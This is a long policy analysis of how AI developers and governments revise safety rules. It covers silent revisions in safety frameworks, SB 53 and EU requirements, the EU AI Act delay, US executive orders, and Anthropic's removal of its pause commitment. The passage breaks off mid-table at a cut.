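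Both agreements have gaps in membership. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, but Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris Call. No Chinese company signed the Accord, and neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. A developer deciding whether to hold back a model would still have to guess what several of its strongest competitors will do.

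Developers could make a stronger agreement that takes effect only once a named group of them has joined, so that no company is bound while its main rivals are free. It would also need a common trigger for holding models back and a penalty for companies that ignore the trigger. Competition law is one obstacle, because regulators may treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as collusion. Governments could remove that obstacle by authorising the agreement or by imposing the same delay on all developers.

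## Explain, itemise and schedule the revision

A developer with a good reason to revise a commitment still has to revise it in a way that other people can check. Those people need to know what changed, who agreed to the change, when it takes effect and which models it covers. Developers usually leave out some of this information, and the law does not yet require all of it.

### What developers leave out

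The best evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (September 2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and any explanations they had published for their revisions. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and recorded which ones the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or moved to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a test result.

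For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What a reader could learn from the explanation | Changes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which commitment, or which type, had changed and in what direction | 140 | 36% |
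| Which commitment or type had changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's explanation does not identify. The rate is 64% (252 of 392) on the strict reading, which counts partly mentioned changes as silent, and 30% (118 of 392) on the lenient reading, which does not.

Microsoft made only a partial mention of its new schedule for reviewing its framework, writing that it was "adjusting the update cadence" but not that it had doubled the interval. Google DeepMind did something similar with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had applied when progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", which the next version changed to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its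 capability levels, but without the "2x" or the dates, two evaluators who agreed that progress had sped up by half could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models. In the next version, it kept only a clause that lets it use outside evaluators at its discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions the change.

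Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Where developers had published an explanation, it did not cover 70% of these weakenings on the strict reading, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers mention the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they less often say which way the commitment changed. This may not be deliberate, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

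The study's only human author, Zhu, also wrote the coding rules. The other coders were all versions of Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is one of the developers studied. When two of these models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they matched Zhu on about three-quarters of the choices between the rows in the table above. After allowing for chance, their agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a mention was full or partial.

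The 64% figure is still fairly robust. It was 67% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, and on the sample the two models' codes gave strict rates only three to six percentage points lower than Zhu's. The lenient rate is less robust, because it fell from 53% to 30% after the same re-examination. The strict rate does fall to 49% if each section of a framework counts once, however many commitments in it changed. Zhu did not compare AI developers with other industries, so we can't tell whether they are unusually bad at this.

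### Lists and marked-up copies

A longer explanation doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of the RSP, but 58 of its 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary elsewhere, whereas the changelog for version 2.0 described 11 separate changes.

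A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, works better than a written summary. Anthropic published one for the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Zhu found all five material changes marked in it. The written summaries mentioned only three of the five. But a redline does not show which edits matter. Of the 15 passages marked in this one, six were purely editorial. A redline of a full rewrite might be almost unreadable.

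Developers should therefore publish a redline and a list of every material change, marking whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment and putting those that weaken it first. Zhu proposes requiring such a list by law. The main objection is the work involved, but even at an hour per entry, one person could have listed Anthropic's 86 changes in about two weeks.

Every revision also needs a new version number, and the old text should stay online. In 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text that was also numbered 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones available.

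### What the law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the largest developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge which changes count.

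Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept more detailed duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They must assess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate or they are not following it. A serious incident could be such a reason. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.

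| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | RSP version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer must explain | Why it made the change | How and why it made the change | The differences from the previous version |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after confirming the update, to the EU's AI Office | The day the change takes effect |
| Regular check | Yearly review of the framework | Yearly assessment of the framework and of compliance with it | Outside review of compliance, about once a year |

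A developer's justification can give one reason for dozens of changes. In March 2026 Anthropic revised its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it uses to meet legal requirements. It said it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers learn the motive from this, but not whether a model would now reach a given tier sooner or later. They also couldn't compare the texts, because Anthropic's site no longer offered the three earlier versions when Zhu looked.

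The EU's requirement to describe "how" a framework changed comes closer to requiring a list of changes, but a company could probably satisfy it with a line such as "we updated our thresholds". Zhu found that the strict silent revision rate was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for later ones. Those figures come from only five and three revisions, so they show only that silent revision has not obviously become less common.

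Writing on behalf of the Midas Project, which monitors these policies, Gallagher argues more broadly in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that current law does not stop companies from weakening their commitments. By her account, Anthropic's compliance framework sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed RSP remains voluntary. If so, Anthropic can revise the RSP without triggering the 30-day duty.

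She is right that a company can lawfully weaken its framework if it explains the change. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance document. A developer that described a weakening as an improvement could violate that ban, unless it did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

### Who should approve the change

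Under version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This separates the people who propose a change from those who approve it, but the trust can only advise.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, lets the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. None of these additions lets the trust block a change to the policy. The trust also has a say over risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors, but the board could remove that power without the trust's vote.

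It makes more sense to match the approver to what could go wrong than to require high-level approval for everything. In 2024, Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve evaluations in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. A developer can let technical staff replace a test with one that measures the same thing better, and have the board approve changes to thresholds. Weakening a safeguard against permanent harm should also need the consent of people with no financial stake in the next release.

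Such a body might block a correction that the company badly needs, or lack the expertise to judge it. Requiring it to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons would reduce both problems. Whoever approves the revision should work from the full list of changes, because directors who see only a summary are likely to miss the same changes that outside readers miss.

Gallagher would go further and have someone other than developers write the standards. In the United States, a private board of experts under a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to companies. No equivalent exists for AI, so for now the practical question is how much say outsiders should have over the rules that developers write.

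### How much notice to give

None of the three sets of rules requires advance notice to the public. Anthropic can publish a new RSP on the day it takes effect, and under SB 53 a developer can explain a change up to a month after making it. In either case, objections come too late to affect the decision, and people who relied on the old rule have no time to adjust before it changes.

The right amount of notice depends on how much the delay costs and how much it helps those people. Suppose the developer in the earlier example of the outside laboratory is 85% sure that the test is useless. Dropping the test would bring a benefit of $60 million if the developer is right and damage of $100 million if it is wrong, and either would build up evenly over two years. The expected gain from dropping the test is $36 million (0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 100), or $1.5 million a month, so three months' notice costs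 $4.5 million. The developer should give that notice if it spares the laboratory and its customers $6 million of the $10 million they stood to lose. Another three months would cost a further $4.5 million, and would not be worthwhile if it spared them only $2 million more.

Notice also gives outsiders a chance to find a mistake in the developer's reasoning, which is a reason to give somewhat more notice than this calculation suggests. A developer tightening a safeguard can usually act at once.

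Frequent revisions make notice less useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. By then the company had revised the policy four times since 24 February, about once every five weeks. Several of these revisions were small, and prompt clarifications are useful. But few legislators or customers will read a new version every five weeks, so a developer should hold changes that aren't urgent and announce them together.

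### Existing models and future models

When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule normally applies to past events too. In prospective overruling, the court applies the new rule only to events after its decision. The Illinois Supreme Court did this in *Molitor v. Kaneland Community Unit District* (1959), a lawsuit over a school bus accident in which a boy, Thomas Molitor, was burned. State law protected school districts from such lawsuits. The court abolished that protection, but only for Molitor's case and later accidents, because districts had relied on the old rule when deciding how much insurance to buy.

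The US Supreme Court allowed state courts to overrule prospectively in 1932, and often did so itself for a time. It largely abandoned the practice in criminal cases in 1987 and in civil cases in 1993. The justices objected that prospective overruling treats people in the same position differently, and that announcing rules for the future is a legislature's job. Neither objection has much force against a developer, which writes rules for the future whenever it publishes a framework.

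A developer can revise prospectively by applying a weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the change takes effect. Customers who chose an existing model for its safeguards then keep those safeguards. This approach also answers the suspicion that the developer changed the rule to release a particular model, because models already in training stay under the old rule. Anthropic did part of this in version 3.0, when it promised to maintain or improve the protections on its existing models.

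However, later models are usually more capable, so weakening a rule only for future models can leave the strictest safeguards on the least dangerous models. This approach reduces the losses of people who relied on the old rule, but it doesn't make the new rule any safer. The developer still has to show that the weaker rule is good enough for the models it will cover. There is also little point in keeping a safeguard on old models if it has proved useless and nobody relies on it. A stricter rule should normally cover existing models too, where the developer still controls them.

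### When to review next

A developer that sets review dates in advance has less freedom to reconsider a rule just when a model is about to break it. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, has a well-tested procedure for scheduled reviews. Countries first agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the century. As the evidence of damage grew, they agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

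They did this through what the treaty calls an adjustment:

1. At least every four years, the countries assess the limits against the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information.
2. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts to report on that information.
3. Any country that wants to change a limit must have its proposal circulated at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
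4. The countries try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries.
5. The new limit binds every country six months after formal notice, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it.

An adjustment can change only the limits and timetable for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A safety framework could similarly let scheduled reviews change numbers, tests and deadlines, but require a slower procedure and outside consent to remove a commitment.

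The countries have mostly used adjustments to tighten limits, but they can also use them to loosen limits. In 2018 they allowed small amounts of some CFC substitutes for a few extra uses, including existing fire-protection equipment and treating burns. The exception was for a stated need and a limited period, and it left the phase-out in place.

The treaty had advantages that a developer lacks. Industry found affordable substitutes for CFCs, and the countries appointed the expert panels jointly. A panel chosen by one company would be less credible, so several developers might do better to share one. Four years between reviews is also far too long for AI, and six months would be more suitable. Anthropic already promises a risk report every three to six months, which could supply much of the evidence. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether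 to update the state's definitions of terms such as "frontier model", though only the legislature can change them.

Regular reviews also give a developer more chances to weaken its rules. To limit this, the existing rule should stay in force unless the review finds evidence for changing it. Emergencies will still require unscheduled changes. The developer should be free to tighten a rule between reviews, but should need its outside body's consent to loosen one.

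### A specimen notice

This notice continues the example of the outside laboratory, but here the developer replaces the test instead of dropping it. The company, dates and results are invented.

| Part of the notice | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Version 4.1 replaces version 4.0. This page links to a redline and to every earlier version. |
| Change 1 (weaker) | Old: "An outside laboratory will test each new model for six weeks before release." New: "An outside laboratory will test each new model for two weeks before release." |
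| Change 2 (stronger) | Old: no minimum standard for the test. New: "We will not release a model unless the test finds at least 30 of 40 faults that an independent evaluator has planted in a copy of it." |
| Other changes | None. |
| What we learned | In January the laboratory ran the old and new tests on a copy of our latest model containing 40 planted faults. The six-week test found 3 and the two-week test found 31. The laboratory has published both sets of results. |
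| Our interest | We will earn more by releasing models four weeks sooner. The board did not count this as a reason for the change. |
| People who relied on the old rule | The laboratory asked for three months to reassign its staff, and we will pay for the tests it has already scheduled. Two customers have contracts that mention the six-week test. We will keep running it for them until those contracts end. |
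| Approval | The chief executive proposed the changes. On 26 February 2027 the board approved them by seven votes to one, and our outside safety panel, whose members own no shares in the company, consented. We attach the panel's reasons and those of the director who voted against. |
| Notice | We published this notice and sent the new text to the EU's AI Office on 1 March 2027. Anyone may object by 15 April, and we will reply publicly by 15 May. The changes take effect on 1 June unless we withdraw them. |
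| Models covered | Models whose training begins on or after 1 June 2027. The model we are training now stays under the six-week rule. |
| Next review | 1 December 2027, or sooner if anyone finds a dangerous fault that the new test missed. The new rule stays in force unless the review produces evidence for changing it. |

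## When a government revises its AI rules

When a government changes an AI rule, it affects companies that had to obey it, whereas a developer that drops a safety commitment is changing a rule it set for itself. Some of those companies may have spent heavily to comply. Even loosening the rule can hurt a company that prepared for the strict version while its competitors waited.

Unlike developers, governments may also change course because voters asked them to. In a 1983 case about car safety, Justice William Rehnquist called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. But all the justices, including Rehnquist, agreed that the agency had acted unlawfully. It had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts without considering whether to keep the airbag requirement. An agency can reconsider a rule because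 of an election, but it still has to justify what it decides.

### What a US agency has to explain

The Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how US agencies make decisions, tells courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. The change-in-position doctrine applies this standard to agencies that reverse themselves. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a unanimous US Supreme Court explained that the doctrine exists because agencies should not mislead the companies they regulate.

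A court first asks whether the agency's policy has changed at all, so a company must point to a position that the agency actually took. White Lion and another company applied to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected their applications for lack of strong scientific evidence. The companies complained that the FDA's earlier guidance had led them to expect an easier test. Justice Samuel Alito accepted that applicants may have got that impression, but he found that the FDA had never promised to accept weaker studies and that its demand for a comparison with tobacco-flavoured products followed naturally from its earlier advice.

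An agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts, used to excuse a single passing swear word. In 2004 it announced that one could be enough to break the ban, and it later applied this policy to awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. The FCC acknowledged that it was departing from its earlier decisions, and reasoned that excusing isolated swearing would encourage more of it and that technology had made bleeping easier. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was sufficient. An agency doesn't have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, as long as it believes so, has good reasons and stays within its statute.

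Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the agency should also have to explain why it had changed its policy. His test suits AI developers better than the majority's, since developers can't cite an election to justify a change. Fox eventually won in 2012, when the Court set aside the FCC's findings against it because the FCC had announced the new policy only after the broadcasts.

The *Fox* majority required a fuller explanation when an agency's new findings contradict its old ones. Suppose a regulator required developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, after finding that this was a real danger. If it later dropped the tests because they cost too much, an ordinary explanation would be enough. If it dropped them because it now found the models harmless, it would have to explain what was wrong with its earlier finding or what it had learned since.

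An agency also owes a fuller explanation when people have seriously relied on the old policy. From 1978 the Labor Department accepted that car dealers did not have to pay overtime to service advisers, the staff who discuss repairs with customers. Dealers and advisers negotiated pay on that basis for decades. In 2011 the department reversed itself with barely any explanation, which exposed dealers to claims for back pay. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Court refused to defer to the new regulation.

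*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) is more relevant to safety frameworks, because the memo that created the policy at issue included a disclaimer that it gave no one any rights. The policy deferred deportation, two years at a time, for about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The government argued that, because of the disclaimer, nobody could rely on the policy. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, thought the disclaimer was relevant but did not excuse the department from considering the people who had begun degrees, started careers and bought homes. After considering their reliance on the policy, the department could have decided that it counted for little. The Court also refused to consider new reasons that the department supplied nine months after its decision to end the policy.

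In *White Lion*, the U.S. Supreme Court made reliance harder to prove. The FDA had said in 2020 that it would concentrate its enforcement on e-cigarettes with cartridges, and the companies, which sold bottled liquids, said they had expected more lenient treatment. The Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, and it contrasted the companies' position with the decades of reliance in *Encino*. An AI company whose business plan assumes that a regulator will not enforce a rule runs the risk that a court will reject its reliance claim for the same reason.

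If courts require decades of reliance, though, no reliance on AI rules can qualify yet. A company can spend more on a data centre in two years than car dealers stood to lose in thirty, so it would make more sense for courts to ask how much people committed and how much of it they can recover.

The FDA did clearly reverse itself on one point. It had told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from children would be "critical", and then did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency". It argued that this made no difference, because it had rejected other companies with similar plans. The Supreme Court sent that argument back to the lower court. Even a company that wins such a case usually gets only a new decision, in which the agency can reach the same result with a better explanation.

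### Legitimate expectations in the European Union

Under the EU principle of legitimate expectations, a person who has acted on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an EU authority may be able to hold the authority to them. In one early case, the European Community had paid a Dutch dairy farmer named Mulder to stop selling milk for five years, to help reduce a surplus. During that time it introduced quotas based on how much milk each farm had sold in an earlier year, so his quota was zero when he returned. In 1988 the Court of Justice held that he was entitled to expect that he would not suffer for doing what the Community had encouraged him to do.

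The principle doesn't entitle businesses to expect that a legislature will leave the law as it is, especially if a careful business would have seen the change coming, and an overriding public interest can defeat even a clear assurance. But *Mulder* is a useful precedent for AI regulators who want developers to act early. If a government persuaded a developer to pause, and then rationed computing power according to how much each company had used during the pause, developers would learn not to cooperate next time.

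### The delay of the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and have the systems assessed. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, and a year later to systems built into products such as medical devices and toys.

In July 2025 the chief executives of 44 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the EU's AI Act, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was no pause and no grace period.

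Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the original proposal, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes it, the duties would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready. Companies would then have six or 12 months to comply, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Tying the date to the standards addressed the cause of the delay. But CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies now had more uncertainty than clarity, because nobody knew when the duties would start.

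Legislators replaced the floating dates with fixed ones. The European Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the duties to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in products from 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The separate duties on general-purpose models, which cover the most advanced AI, stayed in place.

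The legislators wrote in the regulation's preamble that standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies, so keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than they thought justified. Outsiders can check these facts, which bear on whether companies could carry out the rules. The facts mostly show that compliance would have been expensive rather than impossible, since a company can meet the requirements without following an official standard. Governments also caused part of the problem, because member states should have appointed their authorities by August 2025.

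The legislators handled the timing badly. The delay took legal effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, so for eight months companies had to prepare for a date that would probably move. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE had asked legislators to pass the delay as a separate law under a faster procedure, leaving more time to debate substantive changes. That would have been better for companies and for critics of the package.

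Many companies welcomed the delay. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported relief among banks, and ITPro's *'This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market'* described the same in industry more widely. Few companies seem to have complained publicly that they had prepared too early. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported that the proposal alone had slowed compliance spending and unsettled people who work in AI governance, though experts told him that companies might still do better to prepare early.

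A company that had prepared could not easily claim a legitimate expectation. Regnier's assurance was about as clear as one can be, but he spoke for the Commission, and only Parliament and the member states could change the date. The company would also lose less from a delay than from a repeal. Suppose it spent €2 million that would otherwise have earned 6% a year. Spending it 16 months early cost about €160,000. If the company has to redo a fifth of the work because the standards came late, it loses another €400,000. Its total loss is then €560,000, compared with €2 million if the EU had repealed the duties.

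But the law's grace period may put the company at a more lasting disadvantage. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. When legislators moved the start date, they moved this cut-off too. Joana Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, as saying that hiring software launched before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this rewards companies for rushing out their riskiest systems, since those face the most duties. A rival of the company that prepared could save the whole €2 million this way.

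Legislators could have delayed the duties but left the cut-off at August 2026. Companies that launched a system after that date would then have had until December 2027 to make it comply. Some would have had to modify products already on sale, but they would have known this at launch.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint to Lagodinsky's. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay has only given the EU more time. Either way, the delay is justified only if the Commission uses it to get the standards and guidance ready. If it fails, companies will have good reason to expect another delay and to put off preparing again.

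### US orders on advanced models

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation to collect these reports every quarter, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

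The change-in-position doctrine did not apply to the revocation, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. If Commerce had finished its regulation, it would have had to explain why it no longer needed the reports. Trump's stated reason was that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and he did not say that advanced models had turned out to be less dangerous. But he had given voters fair notice, since the Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order. Because of that promise, and because the order was less than 15 months old, few people can have relied heavily on it.

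In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. The legal publication Lawfare later wrote that developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Trump said in the order that he was not creating a licensing regime, but Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that his administration soon moved to create one.

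On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned fully on 1 July. While the restrictions were in place, OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

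The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was probably a change in position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The department would also be controlling a model itself for the first time, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found that the export rules fit this use awkwardly.

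It is harder to say whether the department acknowledged the change or had good reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic said only that the order cited "national security authorities". Customers who had built products on the two models had no warning. A developer that had relied on Trump's words about licensing could not expect much help from the courts either, because after *White Lion* that reliance looks like a belief about how the government will use its powers.

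Courts may never apply the doctrine here. When Congress rewrote the export-control law in 2018, it exempted most decisions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the Act's ban on arbitrary action. A company could probably still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not merely that it had failed to explain its decision.

The department's best defence is that a government may have to stop a dangerous model within hours, and that publishing its reasons could help attackers. That justifies delaying the explanation, but not keeping the standard secret once the emergency is over. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners, but other developers cannot tell from this what they would need to do to avoid the same order. Rozenshtein complains that the government has enormous power over these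 models and no coherent standard for using it. Congress could address this by making such orders expire after 30 days unless the department publishes a reason or shows its evidence to a court.

### How hard each instrument is to undo

The two governments used instruments that differ greatly in how long they are likely to last.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What they have to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
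| Statute | The legislature | Pass another law | The EU took eight months to delay the high-risk duties |
| US agency regulation | The agency, or Congress | The agency usually has to invite public comments, give reasons and defend them in court. Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majority if the president agrees | Commerce never finished its regulation on reporting, so it had nothing to defend |
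| Executive order | The president | Sign another order | Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day |
| Voluntary framework | Anyone who takes part | Stop taking part | Companies can leave the framework in the June 2026 order or the White House Accord |

A government can also leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference hardly mattered to a company that wanted to export a model that summer. But if a rule was never rescinded, a later administration can enforce it again without writing a new one. US courts also rarely review a decision not to enforce a rule, so an agency that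 only stops enforcing one can avoid most of the change-in-position doctrine.

This makes the agency's leadership important. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can dismiss the members of most federal commissions at will. If Congress created an AI commission with seven-year terms, a new president could replace its members on the first day. The new members would still have to invite comments and give reasons before repealing regulations, but they could stop investigations at once. Companies would know this when deciding how seriously to take the rules.

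Congress has other ways to make AI regulation last. It could write the main duties into the statute and leave the agency only the technical details. It could let state attorneys general or injured people sue, so that enforcement would not depend on one agency. It could also create an office to test models and publish the results, similar to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. The office could not enforce the law, but a president who wanted to relax a rule would have to contend with public evidence from people the president could not fire.

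### Stable rules or early flexibility

One reason to keep rules stable is that uncertainty about them does harm even if they never change. The EU's proposed delay slowed spending on compliance months before anyone had voted for it. Kid Parchariyanon, an investor quoted in PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency*, said that start-ups "need clarity more than leniency", because shifting timelines hold up hiring and partnerships. Companies also have little reason to invest in better safeguards when they expect a rule to disappear.

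The case for flexibility is that legislators may be regulating the wrong thing. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building their capacity to act. They reject the assumption that safer AI development always means slower progress, and favour policies that reduce risk with little effect on innovation. Bullock (2026) places this strategy between "permissionless innovation", in which government mostly enforces existing laws, and a precautionary approach that would hold back advanced models until developers had adequately proved them safe.

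A simple calculation with invented values shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is an even chance that a strict safety rule is needed. A government that waits a year learns whether it is needed but misses the first year's protection, which is worth 30.

| Choice | Value if the rule is needed | Value if it is not | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a strict rule that is too hard to repeal | 100 | −60 | 20 |
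| Wait a year, then pass the rule if it is needed | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Pass a strict rule that expires after a year unless renewed | 100 | −15 | 42.5 |

Waiting is better than passing a permanent rule only if the government will be able to act when the year is up. If the chance of that is below 57%, the expected value of waiting falls below 20 (0.57 × 35). This strongly supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on capacity, because a government that waits without hiring experts or gaining access to information has decided not to regulate.

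The temporary rule does best here. It remains better than waiting even if legislators might fail to act at the end of the year, provided they are as likely to renew an old rule as to pass a new one. This is because it provides a year of protection worth 30 if the rule is needed, and the loss is only 15 if it is not. Waiting would be better if the loss from a year of strict regulation were more than 30, so someone who thinks AI companies would move abroad within months should prefer to wait. Anyone who thinks one unregulated year could allow a catastrophe should prefer to act now, even if the rule will be hard to repeal.

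Companies may wait out the year of a temporary rule instead of investing in compliance. Legislators could reduce this problem by putting the expiry date only on the expensive restrictions and making permanent the parts that cost little and that any later policy would need, such as reporting duties and whistleblower protection. Winter and Bullock's strategy also depends on some stability, because a government can't build expertise in an office that each new president closes.

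## A worked case: Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Few revisions of a safety commitment have left as much evidence. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered critics in public. Events since then have begun to test the commitment's replacement.

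### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of the RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. It promised to pause whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe. If a test indicated that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, Anthropic would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

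Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own, because accepting it on those grounds could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for policies like the RSP, calls the pause commitment perhaps the RSP's "most notable aspect" and stresses that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

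In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic described the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic repeated those words in versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 stayed in force until February 2026. But in another footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a much wider one.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
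| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct matters | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other leading AI developer |
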